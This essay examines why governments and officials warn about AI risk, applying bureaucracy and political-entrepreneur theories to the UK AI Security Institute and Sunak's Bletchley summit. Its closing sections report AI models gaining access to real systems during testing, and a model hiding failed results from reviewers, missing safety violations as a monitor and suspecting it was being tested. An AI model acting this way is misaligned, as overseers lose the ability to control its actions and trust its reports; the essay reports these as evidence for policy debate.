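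An early warning based on weak evidence could improve such an institute's moral reputation with worried citizens and damage its technical reputation with computer scientists. Carpenter's theory therefore implies that officials have a reason to care about warnings even if those warnings bring in no money, but it doesn't predict in general whether officials will exaggerate.

### Hiding mistakes

*Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (2007), by the economist Clare Leaver, models regulators who want to do a good job but also want to look competent. The phrase "minimal squawk" goes back to Hilton, who suggested in 1972 that regulators keep companies from complaining in the hope of getting a job in the industry.

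In the model, a regulator must be either tough or generous towards an electricity company. Toughness is correct if the company's costs are low and generosity if they are high, and the two cases are equally likely. The company knows its costs, but the regulator has only a signal of them, which is more accurate if she is able. She gets satisfaction W from a correct decision. She also gets δ times the probability that an outside judge, such as a future employer, assigns to her being able. The company announces that it will complain in public if she is tough when its costs are high, and will otherwise stay silent.

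Suppose that half of all regulators are able, that an able regulator's signal is right 90% of the time, and that a less able regulator's is right 60% of the time. If they all follow their signals, the judge will put the chance that a regulator is able at

- 60% after a correct tough decision;
- 20% after a mistaken tough decision;
- 50% after a generous decision, because nobody finds out whether it was correct.

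A less able regulator whose signal points to low costs can then expect a reputation of 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 20% = 44% if she is tough, compared with a guaranteed 50% if she is generous. An able regulator with the same signal can expect 56% if she is tough.

Toughness gives the less able regulator a better chance of being right, which is worth 0.2W to her. She follows her signal as long as this gain outweighs the loss of reputation, 0.06δ. Once δ is more than about 3.3 times W, she will sometimes be generous against her own evidence, so regulators who mean well are too generous overall. She won't always go against her evidence, because the judge would then take any tough decision as proof of ability.

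Leaver tested this on the state commissions that regulate American electricity companies, assuming that commissioners with short terms worry more about their reputations. She found that longer terms were associated with more price reviews when companies' costs were falling, and that each extra year of term was associated with the average household saving around $20 a year. Cicero Institute's *Squawking & Capture* reports the raw share of companies facing a review, which fell from about 64% in 1982 to about 5% in 1990 in states that shortened terms during the 1980s, and from about 57% to 25% in states that kept long terms.

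These results count against a rival theory in which companies buy off regulators over long terms. They are weaker evidence for Leaver's own theory, since commissioners on short terms may start fewer reviews only because they are still learning the job. The Cicero Institute adds that the two theories overlap in practice, because a large company can both complain loudly and offer jobs.

### Crying wolf and missing the wolf

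In AI testing, the tough decision is to issue a public warning. A developer that thinks a warning is false will protest, and its engineers know the model well enough to embarrass the evaluators. But the developer has no reason to speak up when evaluators clear a dangerous model. Evaluators who fear for their reputations will therefore tend to warn too little.

This depends entirely on which mistakes come to light, and with AI those could be missed dangers rather than false alarms. If evaluators pass a model that later helps someone shut down a hospital's computers, people will ask why they missed the danger. If they wrongly warn about a safe model, the developer might add safeguards, and nobody would learn that the warning was wrong. The numbers above then apply in reverse: a warning leaves the evaluator's reputation at 50%, while staying quiet lowers a less able evaluator's to 44%, so she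 will sometimes warn even when her evidence suggests the model is safe.

Carpenter notes that some patients may take a hazardous drug the FDA approved, while others may die waiting for a good one. The first group is usually easier to identify, so an agency that wants to avoid blame has some reason to approve drugs slowly.

Extended in this way, Leaver's model predicts that evaluators will understate dangers when a developer can quickly dispute the claim, and overstate them when nobody can check it for years. It also predicts that they will warn more strongly after a serious incident, because the incident reminds them that people notice a missed danger.

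### How well the UK institute fits

The AI Security Institute says it designed itself "like a startup in the government". Its 2026 job advert, *Misuse Red Team*, promised researchers "direct lines to No. 10", early access to unreleased models, influence over how the world governs AI, and freedom to pursue their own research bets. These benefits are close to Dunleavy's list of what senior officials want. Few officials get closer to power than Jade Leung did when she was both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser.

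The advert was meant to attract applicants, and what attracts them may differ from what motivates the directors when they brief a minister. It also called the institute the "largest and best-funded" team of its kind in the world. That description fits Niskanen's view that officials seek bigger budgets. The word "largest" may fit Dunleavy's view less well, because he argued that senior officials care more about interesting, high-status work than about the size of their agency.

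Most salary offers in the advert fell between £65,000 and £145,000. The top figure combined a base salary of £74,605 with a "technical allowance" of £70,395, and the post was outside the government's usual pay framework for digital staff. The Alan Turing Institute, a research institute in London, advertised a two-year post that same summer at £45,505 to £51,465, though the jobs may differ in seniority. Niskanen's original theory links pay to the size of the budget. Here pay depends on the scope of the role and the person's experience, and the two highest grades differ only in their technical allowance. This suits a unit built around specialists better than one built around managers with large staffs. But competition from AI companies would push up pay in any agency that needed these skills, whatever its directors wanted.

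The institute also obtained some freedom from the normal hiring rules. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) explains that civil service posts normally require fair and open competition, but the law allows exceptions. In 2024 the institute told the commission that it was competing for people who expected to go from application to starting work in about a week. The commission piloted "Class Approvals", which let the institute hire a small number of people for certain kinds of role without open competition if it met set conditions, such as holding technical and behavioural interviews. The commission later expanded the scheme.

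The case for the exception relied on urgency and on skills that the government lacked. Urgency would have been harder to argue if the institute had considered the technology safe, so presenting AI as a risk may have brought it a gain that would not appear in its budget. Dunleavy's theory explains this well, since officials were changing how their agency worked. Budget maximization explains it almost as well, because an agency that wants to grow also wants to hire fast. But it explains the selective hiring less well, because Niskanen's bureaucrat could have filled more posts, more cheaply, with ordinary civil servants.

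The institute's staffing raises a separate worry about its judgement. Leaver recommends longer contracts and fewer mid-career professionals who care strongly about their peers and their next job. The institute's recruits from AI companies may well be such professionals. The commission also describes exceptions as a way to obtain specialist skills for a fixed period. If Leaver is right, these recruits will be unusually sensitive to criticism, which could lead them to warn too little or too much about AI risk, depending on whose opinion they value.

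The UK institute only tests and advises, and its account of its own work includes no power to block a release. In the United States, by contrast, nobody can legally sell a prescription drug until the FDA has approved it. Officials who wanted the largest possible budget would badly want a similar power over AI, because a legal duty to examine every advanced model would guarantee work, and therefore money, for as long as companies kept building them. The officials Dunleavy describes would be less keen, because licensing brings fixed procedures, backlogs and court cases.

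Ministers and Parliament decide whether to license AI models, so without evidence of what the institute's officials asked for, their lack of licensing power shows little about what they want. The advisory role would be the best evidence for bureau-shaping if the officials had chosen it.

Reputation matters more to the institute than to the FDA, which can insist on seeing a company's data. The institute needs developers to believe that its testing is useful and discreet, and it needs ministers to believe that its findings matter. A blunt public warning might please ministers but lose the trust of developers.

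The institute says it is putting more than £15 million into grants for outside researchers. Both theories can explain this. Niskanen's theory is that grants add to the budget and create grateful allies, while Dunleavy's is that they let a small staff direct a whole field without managing it. The grants are slightly awkward for Dunleavy, though, because officials in his theory give away dull work, and they would presumably rather keep research on controlling advanced AI.

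Dunleavy's theory allows for budget maximization. As Dollery and Hamburger explain, the theory makes it more likely where the core budget is most of the total, because there the extra money reaches the officials who ask for it. The UK institute does much of its research with its own staff. Even if all £15 million of those grants came out of a single year's £66 million, most of the money would probably remain in the core. So on Dunleavy's reasoning, its directors have more to gain from a bigger grant than the head of a benefits department does. In a later restatement, *The bureaucracy as an interest group* (2019), Dunleavy similarly says that some top officials may supply too much, for example in defence, while others cut too far, for example in welfare.

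### Can "influence" explain anything?

The main problem with this view is that almost any behaviour can count as seeking influence. A critic can interpret an agency's growth as a bid for more weight in government, its staying small as a wish to be elite, a loud warning as a bid for attention, and silence as a way to protect its credibility. Every agency has several audiences, so a critic can nearly always find one that liked what the agency did.

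Shaw adds that officials may reshape a department simply because they think it will work better. The UK institute's founders could have wanted a small, well-paid team near the prime minister only because such a team is good at testing AI models.

A critic can avoid some of this by naming the audience and the expected behaviour in advance. It would count against Dunleavy's bureau-shaping theory if the institute's leaders lobbied for a large licensing office, with hundreds of inspectors doing standard checks, and accepted less contact with Downing Street in return. Niskanen would have expected them to make that trade. It would also count against Dunleavy's theory if, as testing became routine, the leaders kept the repetitive evaluations in-house and gave the new research to outsiders.

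Someone could test the claim about reputation by sorting the institute's warnings and reassurances into those that developers could refute within months and those that nobody could test for years, then later checking the accuracy of each group. If reputation drives the warnings, the quickly testable statements should turn out too mild and the others too alarming. If the errors in each group were small and were too mild as often as too alarming, fear for its reputation would explain very little of what the institute says.

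## The view that politicians take up AI risk to raise their standing: Sunak and Bletchley

A prime minister usually has only a few years in office, and much of what he wants depends on people noticing him, whereas officials can stay in post for decades without the public hearing of them. Critics of politicians who warn about AI therefore tend to have in mind the political entrepreneur, who invests effort in a new issue in the hope of votes, office, influence or a legacy, rather than Niskanen's or Dunleavy's bureaucrat. Rishi Sunak, who hosted the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023, looks at first like a clear example.

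### What a political entrepreneur invests

The idea owes a lot to the American political scientist John Kingdon, who wrote about "policy entrepreneurs" in 1984. According to *So you want to be a policy entrepreneur?* (Mintrom, 2019), Kingdon defined them by their willingness to invest time, energy, reputation and sometimes money "in the hope of a future return". The return might be a better job or the satisfaction of seeing a government adopt a favourite policy. Kingdon distinguished policy entrepreneurs from typical elected politicians, so the term fits a prime minister only loosely. A prime minister can put almost anything on the agenda at home, but abroad Sunak had to persuade other governments to spend time on his issue, much as a campaigner would.

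Schneider and Teske (1992), in *Toward a Theory of the Political Entrepreneur*, studied where political entrepreneurs appear in American suburban governments. Spare budget money that an entrepreneur could redirect affected the odds more than most factors, and the difficulty of getting people to act together also mattered. In a later book, they argued that public entrepreneurs weigh costs and benefits much as private risk-takers do, and exploit situations in which everyone would gain from cooperation but nobody organises it. International talks on AI were in roughly that state in early 2023.

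A new issue is especially tempting to a politician who is losing on the old ones. De Vries and Hobolt (2012), in *When dimensions collide*, tested this on European parties that raised European integration as an issue. Voters who cared about integration were more likely to back parties that were losing on the established issues, and parties that pushed the new issue did better at elections. But their 2015 follow-up, *Issue entrepreneurship and multiparty competition*, notes that traditional models expect opposition parties to raise new issues. Sunak was behind in the polls, but he led the government, so voters could ask why he didn't fix the old problems first.

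A made-up example shows why it helps if nobody owns the issue yet. Suppose that each issue carries a fixed amount of credit, which the public shares out among politicians according to the effort it has seen from each. Health care carries 100 units of credit, and other politicians have already put in 90 units of effort. AI risk carries only 20, because few voters think about it, but others have put in just 5. A politician with 10 units of effort to spend would earn

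100 × 10/(10 + 90) = 10

on health care, and

20 × 10/(10 + 5) ≈ 13.3

on AI risk. He does better on the small issue. But if he spends another 10 units on AI risk, his total there rises only to 16, a gain of 2.7, whereas the same effort on health care would still earn him 10. Once he has made his name on AI, he should move on.

So if a politician takes up AI risk to raise his standing, we should expect him to prefer events that many people see, spend little compared with the attention he gets, attach his own name to the issue, and lose interest once he has collected most of the credit.

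The prediction about losing interest needs some care, because Mintrom lists tenacity among the essential attributes of a policy entrepreneur. A politician who wants a new law has to keep working until it passes, even if press coverage ends first. How long he persists is therefore evidence of whether he wanted the law or the attention.

Kingdon also tried to explain when entrepreneurs succeed. Cairney (2018), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, describes three "streams" that mostly run separately:

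- *problems*, which compete for the attention of leaders who have to ignore most of them;
- *policies*, which experts and campaigners develop slowly, often long before anyone asks for them;
- *politics*, meaning whatever gives leaders a motive to act.

Major change becomes possible in a short "window of opportunity" when all three come together. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) explains that a crisis, an accident or an entrepreneur can open the window. Leaders' attention shifts faster than anyone can design a policy, so successful entrepreneurs have a solution ready and wait for a problem to attach it to.

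Cairney adds that the attention a problem gets depends more on policymakers' beliefs and on persuasion than on the problem's size. If he is right, a prime minister's sudden interest in AI risk is little evidence that the risk is large or that it is small.

### From February to October 2023

Sunak's interest in AI predates the summer when AI risk became big news. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) advises former ministers on new jobs. Its *Advice Letter* (2025) on his post at Microsoft lists his relevant meetings as prime minister, including one with OpenAI on 13 February 2023. OpenAI demonstrated a model there, but the recorded subject was the use of AI in public services, not its dangers. In March the government published a white paper that promised "a pro-innovation approach" and gave extreme risks very little space.

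On 24 May the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic came to Downing Street. They posed for photographs with Sunak before sitting down in the cabinet room (Perrigo, 2025, *Ground zero for AI safety*). Days later, hundreds of scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sunak announced the summit in June, around the time of his first trip to the White House. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023) describes policymakers at that moment as "in a state of panic".

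All three of Kingdon's streams are easy to find here. ChatGPT and the extinction statement supplied the problem. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which brings scientists together to agree on the state of the evidence, supplied a solution that governments already knew. Sunak had a motive to act because his party was heading for defeat. But Cairney complains that most scholars apply Kingdon's scheme superficially, because its metaphors are flexible enough to suit nearly any case. The good fit shows that Sunak chose his moment well, but he would have had reason to do that even if he was sincere.

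Sunak was in serious political trouble. Labour led the Conservatives by roughly 15 to 20 points in most polls that autumn, and on 19 October it won two formerly safe Conservative seats in by-elections. That same day, Milligan and Deutsch (2023) reported in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI* that he wanted countries attending the summit to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm".

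### The October speech

A week later, on 26 October, Sunak spoke at the Royal Society (*Prime Minister's speech on AI*, 2023). He began by saying that it would have been easier to talk about AI's opportunities, and that this was the speech he really wanted to give. He then warned that AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons, help terrorists spread fear, and assist with cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. In "the most unlikely but extreme cases", he said, humanity could lose control of AI completely. He also published the government's analysis of the risks, with an assessment by the intelligence agencies, and called this highly unusual.

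Sunak heavily qualified his warnings. He said that nobody needed to lose sleep over the extreme risks yet, that he didn't want to be alarmist, and that some experts thought they would never happen. But he argued that the consequences would be so serious that leaders had to act even if the chance was small, especially when the developers were worried. Heale (2023), in *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI*, still thought "Dr Doom" was a fitting nickname for parts of the speech.

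The speech does fairly well when judged by Kaufmann's signs of threat inflation. Sunak mentioned the worst case but called it unlikely, and he acknowledged that experts disagree. A critic could object that audiences remember "extinction" and forget the qualifications. That may well be true, but the same objection would probably apply to any politician who mentioned the possibility.

Sunak's safety measures cost little compared with the rest of his programme. He pointed to £100 million already committed to a taskforce on AI safety and announced a permanent AI Safety Institute. In the same speech he cited almost £1 billion for a supercomputer and £2.5 billion for quantum computers. He refused to "rush to regulate", asking how anyone could write sensible laws for something they didn't yet fully understand. One researcher, in a reaction collected by the Science Media Centre, thought this inconsistent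 because Sunak had said that companies shouldn't mark their own homework, yet he seemed content to let them continue.

The speech was also openly about Sunak, and is a very clear example of the personal branding the theory describes. Three times he contrasted the right thing to do with the easy thing, and near the end he asked listeners to trust him "to make the right long-term decisions". The Conservative Party slogan on the stage behind him was "Long-term decisions for a brighter future".

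### Two days at Bletchley Park

The summit took place on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. In her opening speech, *Secretary of State Michelle Donelan opens the AI Safety Summit*, the technology secretary recalled how the best scientific minds had gathered there to serve their country. Holding the summit there suggested that Britain had led the world in computing before and could do so again.

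Just over a hundred people attended. They included US vice-president Kamala Harris, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen, UN secretary-general António Guterres and Wu Zhaohui, a Chinese vice-minister of science and technology. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk came from the industry. The government did not invite the Trades Union Congress, which represents most British unions. Hardman observed in *What has Sunak's AI summit achieved?* that this let unions portray Sunak as uninterested in what AI would do to jobs.

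Sunak's closing speech, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), and other accounts describe five main results:

- Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of AI. It refers to the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", close to the wording Sunak had wanted.
- A smaller group of mostly Western governments agreed with leading AI companies to work together on testing new models before release.
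- Britain and the United States each confirmed plans for an AI safety institute.
- The participants backed a report on the state of AI science under Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, with a British secretariat.
- South Korea and France agreed to host further summits.

Much of this lacked substance. Perrigo (2023) noted in *Inside the U.K.'s AI Safety Summit* that there were few details about how governments would get early access to models, and Hardman pointed out that nobody could enforce a voluntary deal. According to Newswav's *Rishi Sunak announces agreement with tech firms to vet AI models* (2023), Sunak accepted that "binding requirements" would probably be necessary one day but thought governments could move faster for now without laws.

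That evening in London, Sunak interviewed Musk on stage. GZERO Media's *OK, Doomer* (2023) called it the biggest celebrity draw of the event. It was also the part that people mocked most. Sunak asked Musk for predictions, let him say unchallenged that work would become optional and that AI would replace human friends, and sought his approval for inviting China. This was a mistake if Sunak was trying to look like a statesman, but it makes more sense if he wanted the technology industry to think well of him.

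### What the critics say

At the time, many people accused Sunak of seeking a legacy, including some who liked the summit. *After the AI summit, Rishi Sunak has a potential legacy to cite*, a Politics.co.uk article, described the summit as something he could cite later and as a new dividing line with Labour. He had started 2023 with five pledges, on inflation, growth, the health service, debt and small boats carrying migrants. These were crowded issues on which voters had firm expectations. Voters had almost no expectations on AI safety, so he was unlikely to disappoint them.

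Other critics focused on Britain's place in the world rather than Sunak's career. Hardman wrote that, for Sunak, leading the conversation about AI was also about the country's identity after Brexit. *Rishi Sunak's three goals for AI summit*, a newspaper column from the week of the summit, argued that only one of the three had much to do with AI. These writers had reason to bring up Britain's standing, since the government had left the European Union partly on the promise that Britain could do more alone. But a government can want both prestige and safety, and a summit on a danger that didn't exist would have been a poor way to gain lasting prestige.

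The most common complaint was about the summit's subject. Kuszynski (2023), in *The AI Safety Summit was undermined by sci-fi catastrophism*, argued from the right that the organisers had dropped real-world concerns for stories about an AI apocalypse. Experts quoted in Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* wanted more attention to harms that AI was already causing. AlgorithmWatch argued in *AI Safety Summit* that whoever gets attention also gets power, and that well-funded organisations with links to technology companies were already working on catastrophic risks.

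AlgorithmWatch may be right about who gains power, but Sunak's choice of subject is weak evidence about his motives. He would have chosen the same narrow agenda if he sincerely feared losing control of AI. If he had wanted votes, he would more likely have talked about jobs and online scams, which people already worried about. But the narrow focus does fit a wish for prestige abroad. Other governments were working on bias and privacy, and the European Union was well ahead of Britain in writing rules, but Britain could still lead on extreme risks. A risk that might end humanity also gave presidents and Chinese ministers a reason to come to England that a conference on productivity would not have.

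### What the defenders say

Matthew Gill of the Institute for Government, a London think tank, defended the summit before and after it happened. In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble* (2023), he conceded most of the critics' account of the motive. Sunak had perhaps less than a year left in office, and might have decided that AI was his best chance of a lasting legacy and a welcome distraction from problems at home. That would explain why he rushed into a global summit before Britain had settled its own policy. But Gill thought Sunak should also "be taken at his word", particularly since the summit was unlikely to win many votes.

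This reply counters the suspicion that Sunak wanted votes, but not the suspicion Gill himself had just raised, that Sunak wanted a legacy. A leader who expects to lose has good reason to care less about votes and more about how historians will judge him.

Gill also argued that it was sensible policy to learn the facts before regulating and to seek international agreement on a technology that crosses borders. He cited Covid as a reason for governments to prepare for unlikely disasters. After the summit, in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, he judged that the results were about as good as anyone could have expected two weeks earlier.

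Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the summit's first day, gave a fuller defence of it in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. He argued that governments had failed to hold a similar conversation about the internet in time, and that the result was daily cyberattacks and other harms. He thought it was plainly in Britain's interest to lead, and that the fair comparison was with no summit at all, since no other country had been competing to host a better one. He considered even the loose framework that came out of the summit useful, because officials and companies work to deadlines and now had some.

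The Biden administration published its most detailed AI policy just before the summit, and Harris gave a separate speech in London. Hardman took this to show that the Americans were not following Sunak's lead. Martin suggested a more optimistic country might have said Britain had pushed a superpower into acting. A policy of that size must have taken months to prepare, so the summit probably affected its timing more than its content.

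Martin was much less comfortable with the talk of extinction. He calls himself a "securo-pragmatist", someone who sees AI as a set of mostly positive technologies with separate, manageable security problems. He recalled that a decade or two earlier, governments had warned in good faith of a "Cyber Pearl Harbor". They were wrong, and they neglected the ordinary software flaws that let criminals and spies steal data on an industrial scale. He thought Sunak had struggled to balance the remote danger against the practical ones, and that Harris had managed it better.

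His example is relevant to the general charge against politicians because the people who exaggerated believed what they were saying. The harm came from where they put their effort, and would have been just as large if they had not believed it.

### What Sunak gained

Sunak got some good coverage in the short term. Gill noticed that the main television news dwelt on driverless cars and possible cures for cancer, which must have pleased Sunak, who was keener on AI's benefits than on its dangers. Musk said the summit would "go down in history as quite important". A columnist in The Independent's *Sunak risked looking like a doofus* also praised the summit, despite doubting that killer robots would destroy anyone, but complained that the public had turned so firmly against the government that it could get no credit even for a success.

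Labour's poll lead had not narrowed by the time Sunak called an election in May 2024, and in July the Conservatives won 121 seats, the fewest in their history. If Sunak hoped that AI would rescue him politically, it clearly didn't. Still, a summit may shift opinion by too little for polls to detect, and nobody can say how he would have done without it.

After the Musk interview, some critics suspected that Sunak wanted a job in Silicon Valley. Nick Clegg, a former deputy prime minister, had already made that move by joining Facebook's owner, Meta. A columnist in The Portugal News (2023) called the suspicion unfair, joking that Sunak's father-in-law "owns half of India" and that Sunak was just an awkward nerd.

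In October 2025 he took paid, part-time posts as a senior adviser to both Microsoft and Anthropic while still a member of Parliament, as SiliconANGLE's *Former UK Prime Minister Rishi Sunak joins Microsoft and Anthropic* (2025) reported. ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) on the Anthropic post called him "the driving force" behind the summit. It acknowledged that he had introduced policies that could benefit a company like Anthropic, directly or indirectly. But the committee did not think anyone could reasonably see the job as a reward, for several reasons:

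- He had met Anthropic only at a roundtable in May 2023, and perhaps at large events.
- The Cabinet Office knew of no decision he had made that was specific to the company.
- Anthropic, by his account, had contacted him after he stopped leading the opposition.

Sunak told ACOBA that he would give the pay from both jobs to The Richmond Project, a charity that he and his wife had founded. Until July 2026, two years after he left office, he could not lobby the British government for either company, start contact with it on their behalf or advise them on government contracts.

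ACOBA's reasoning answers the charge that Sunak did a company a favour and was rewarded later, but it doesn't rule out a less direct benefit. Hosting the summit made him the former leader best known for AI, and that reputation presumably made him more attractive to AI companies, whether or not he planned it. Hersey (2025), in *Microsoft, Anthropic roles for former UK leader Sunak raise lobbying concerns*, points to the worry about access and influence at a time when companies were trying to shape AI rules.

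Still, former prime ministers rarely have trouble finding such work. Sunak had a Stanford business degree and had spent 14 years in finance, and he told ACOBA that this background, not his time in office, made him a natural choice for Anthropic. Morris reports in *Ex-UK Prime Minister Takes on Big Tech Advisory Roles* that he was also advising the bank Goldman Sachs and giving speeches to investment firms, some for more than £150,000 each. The bank and the investment firms would probably have wanted him even without Bletchley. The AI posts may have brought him influence and interesting company, but he gave the money away, so they are poor evidence that he warned about AI to get rich.

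### What Britain gained

Britain gained more from the summit than Sunak did. The institute he announced still exists after a change of government and a change of name, and it now has a larger budget than its American counterpart. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, Britain and South Korea announced that 16 companies had committed to identifying, assessing and managing the risks of their models (Opinio Juris, *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, 2025). Bengio's group published its first full report in January 2025.

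Britain's leadership was harder to keep than to gain. Matthew Gill warned in November 2023 that British influence might already have peaked, because the largest companies were American and other governments were about to write binding rules. Keir Starmer's government dropped an AI bill from its first legislative programme at the last minute. In Nover's *From Sunak to Starmer*, the analyst Scott Bade expected Labour to keep the "niche" Sunak had found for the country but to turn it down "a peg or two". According to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, the summit series had largely abandoned Bletchley's caution by the Paris meeting of February 2025.

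Before the summit, Gill had proposed judging the gamble a success if, in three years, Britain was at the forefront of an international network and secretariat, modelled on the IPCC, that set the world's agenda on AI. By autumn 2026, when the three years ended, Britain had met perhaps half of that test. The scientific report and the institute exist, and Britain is prominent in both. But nobody could say that they set the global agenda. Koopman (2026), in *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*, reported that Andy Burnham was still planning to use Britain's G20 presidency to win support for common rules.

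### Ambition or conviction

The staging of the summit fits political entrepreneurship best. Sunak chose something he could finish within five months, held it at a famous site, and ended it with a celebrity interview that added nothing to AI safety. He spent little money for the attention he got. He avoided new laws, which would have lost him support among companies and in his own party. In his closing speech he spoke of an "extraordinary legacy", although he meant one for future generations.

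The choice of subject fits conviction better. Sunak was meeting AI companies before AI risk was fashionable, though to discuss the uses of AI. The newspaper column that counted his three goals also described him as deeply immersed in the details of large language models. Nick Reiners, another analyst quoted by Nover, thought AI offered Sunak a quick legacy and also "animated him personally". The invitation to China is harder to classify. It annoyed the China hawks in his party, and a serious attempt at global safety needed China, but China's presence also made the summit look more important.

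Sunak's persistence is the least informative evidence of his motives, although it should have been the most useful. He kept the summit process going until Seoul and set up a permanent institute, when a press conference would have been enough to get headlines. But later governments would pay most of the institute's costs, and he proposed no binding rules. He called the election on 22 May 2024, the second day of the Seoul summit, and was out of office six weeks later, so nobody will know whether he would have lost interest.

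Sunak most likely wanted a legacy and also believed in the issue he chose for it, and these motives conflict less than his critics suppose. A politician who wants a legacy needs to be right, or at least to look right many years later, while one who exaggerates a danger to win votes needs voters to believe him only until polling day. Gill warned that Sunak's reputation would suffer if he proved to have overreacted. Wanting a legacy could make a leader too eager to find a great danger, but it also gives him a reason not to invent one. That restraint is weaker for politicians with an election ahead of them, such as the American legislators who ran for Congress on AI risk.

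## The view that governments warn because the evidence warrants it

Niskanen, Dunleavy and the critics of Sunak all explain warnings by what the people giving them want. A simpler explanation is that officials have seen AI do alarming things and would be failing at their jobs if they kept quiet.

Officials can see more than the public can. The British government argued in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* that only governments can run evaluations related to national security, because these require very sensitive knowledge. To find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, a tester has to know which steps are hard, and governments have good reason to keep that information secret.

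The testers' findings have also changed quickly. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the leading systems were up to 90% better than human experts at troubleshooting wet-lab experiments, which involve chemicals and living material. In April 2026 the institute published test results for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. According to CyberScoop, the testers found that it could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks and find and exploit their flaws by itself.

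This pace gives defenders a good argument against Niskanen. The institute presumably wanted money in 2024 as much as in 2026, so that desire can't explain why it raised the alarm when it did, but more capable AI systems can. A critic may answer that ministers had also become more interested in AI, which made it a better time for an agency that wants attention to speak. The Straits Times reported that Burnham found it "unbelievable" how quickly AI had grown as an issue since he took office in July.

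### What followed earlier warnings

Enough time has passed to check some official warnings. On 16 October 2025 Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, raised the possibility of autonomous AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control". According to the House of Lords Library, he said he would choose his words carefully because of the risk of hype, and that he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios".

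Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that in the summer of 2026, while testers were evaluating their security, AI models made by four companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta) gained access to real systems. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details. These incidents look like a mild version of what McCallum had described. But he had spoken only of a potential risk, so a summer without them wouldn't have proved him wrong.

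The Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, made a riskier prediction in June 2026. It warned that AI would transform cyberattack and cyber defence, and added, "The timeline is not years, it is months." Martin reported that by late September software makers had been issuing patches at record rates, but that nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks.

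On 3 November Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents in the coming months. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) noted that experts had not yet seen attackers exploit the newly found flaws at a matching rate. Three weeks later the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) attributed this largely to publicly available hacking software and cheap AI models to run it.

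The June warning looked premature for a few months and then began to look right, but the later evidence doesn't fully confirm it. The NCSC, which confirmed the forecast, also had a share in making it, because it is part of GCHQ, one of the Five Eyes agencies. The number of AI-assisted attacks also depends on how hard investigators look for signs of AI. And AI-assisted attacks could rise without an increase in total attacks, since some criminals may only have changed their tools.

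The NCSC's more careful statements held up best. In November the agency said that attackers were exploiting no new kinds of weakness, and that their tools gave them no capability that a typical attacker lacked. This fits Horne's account, in which AI finds and exploits old flaws faster, better than it fits the grander claims of transformation. It also fits the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), which rated AI "highly likely" to increase attackers' speed and scale but unlikely to change what they want.

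### The letter to Burnham

In a four-page letter sent on 29 November, de Zoete and Burnikell argued roughly the following, as quoted in the press. AI companies increasingly use their own models to develop the next ones, so more of the work could pass to AI systems and speed up, while people become less able to monitor those systems. They add that nobody knows how to ensure that a model consistently does what its developers intend, and that no reliable evidence suggests today's techniques can make much more capable systems safe. They conclude that AI could get ahead of the people trying to control it.

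*UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the directors supported the first step with two company figures. OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares. Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Nobody outside the companies has audited either figure.

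OpenAI's figure measures how much AI its researchers use, and heavy use doesn't necessarily produce much research. Anthropic's figure is more relevant to the argument, but it depends on what the company counts as leading. Both companies also benefit if investors believe their models can do research. It was reasonable for the institute to use these figures, since no others were available. But Kaufmann lists a double standard among the signs of threat inflation, and one way to check for it is to ask whether the institute would accept unaudited company figures as readily if they showed that a model was safe.

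The institute also has its own evidence about monitoring, from its evaluation of GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November. Faisal reports that the model hid failed results from reviewers. When the model reviewed transcripts for safety violations, it missed known violations in 19% of the transcripts, and in 51% when it could also read the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. The extra information made the model a worse supervisor, which is worrying if companies want AI to supervise AI.

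The model suspected it was being tested in 85% of runs. This makes the other numbers harder to interpret, because a model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in real use, or may just play along with an artificial exercise.

The directors wrote that they "believe, though remain highly uncertain" that AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to control them. This doesn't go beyond the evidence, but it is so heavily hedged that it wouldn't be wrong even if AI stayed firmly under control for the next decade. Leaver's model of anxious regulators suggests that officials find such claims the safest to make. Burnham would have learned more from a probability and a date, because a 5% chance of losing control by 2030 calls for very different policies from a 50% chance, though both are uncertain.

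The sentences without hedges deserve more suspicion. The claim that no known method can ensure good behaviour is accurate as far as anyone can tell, and the institute says it has found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it has tested. But "ensure" is a demanding standard. Nobody can ensure that an airline pilot never makes a mistake, and people fly because they know roughly how rarely it happens. Burnham needed to know how often the methods fail and how badly. The complaint about missing evidence on more capable systems is also true, but it would have been true in any year since the institute opened.

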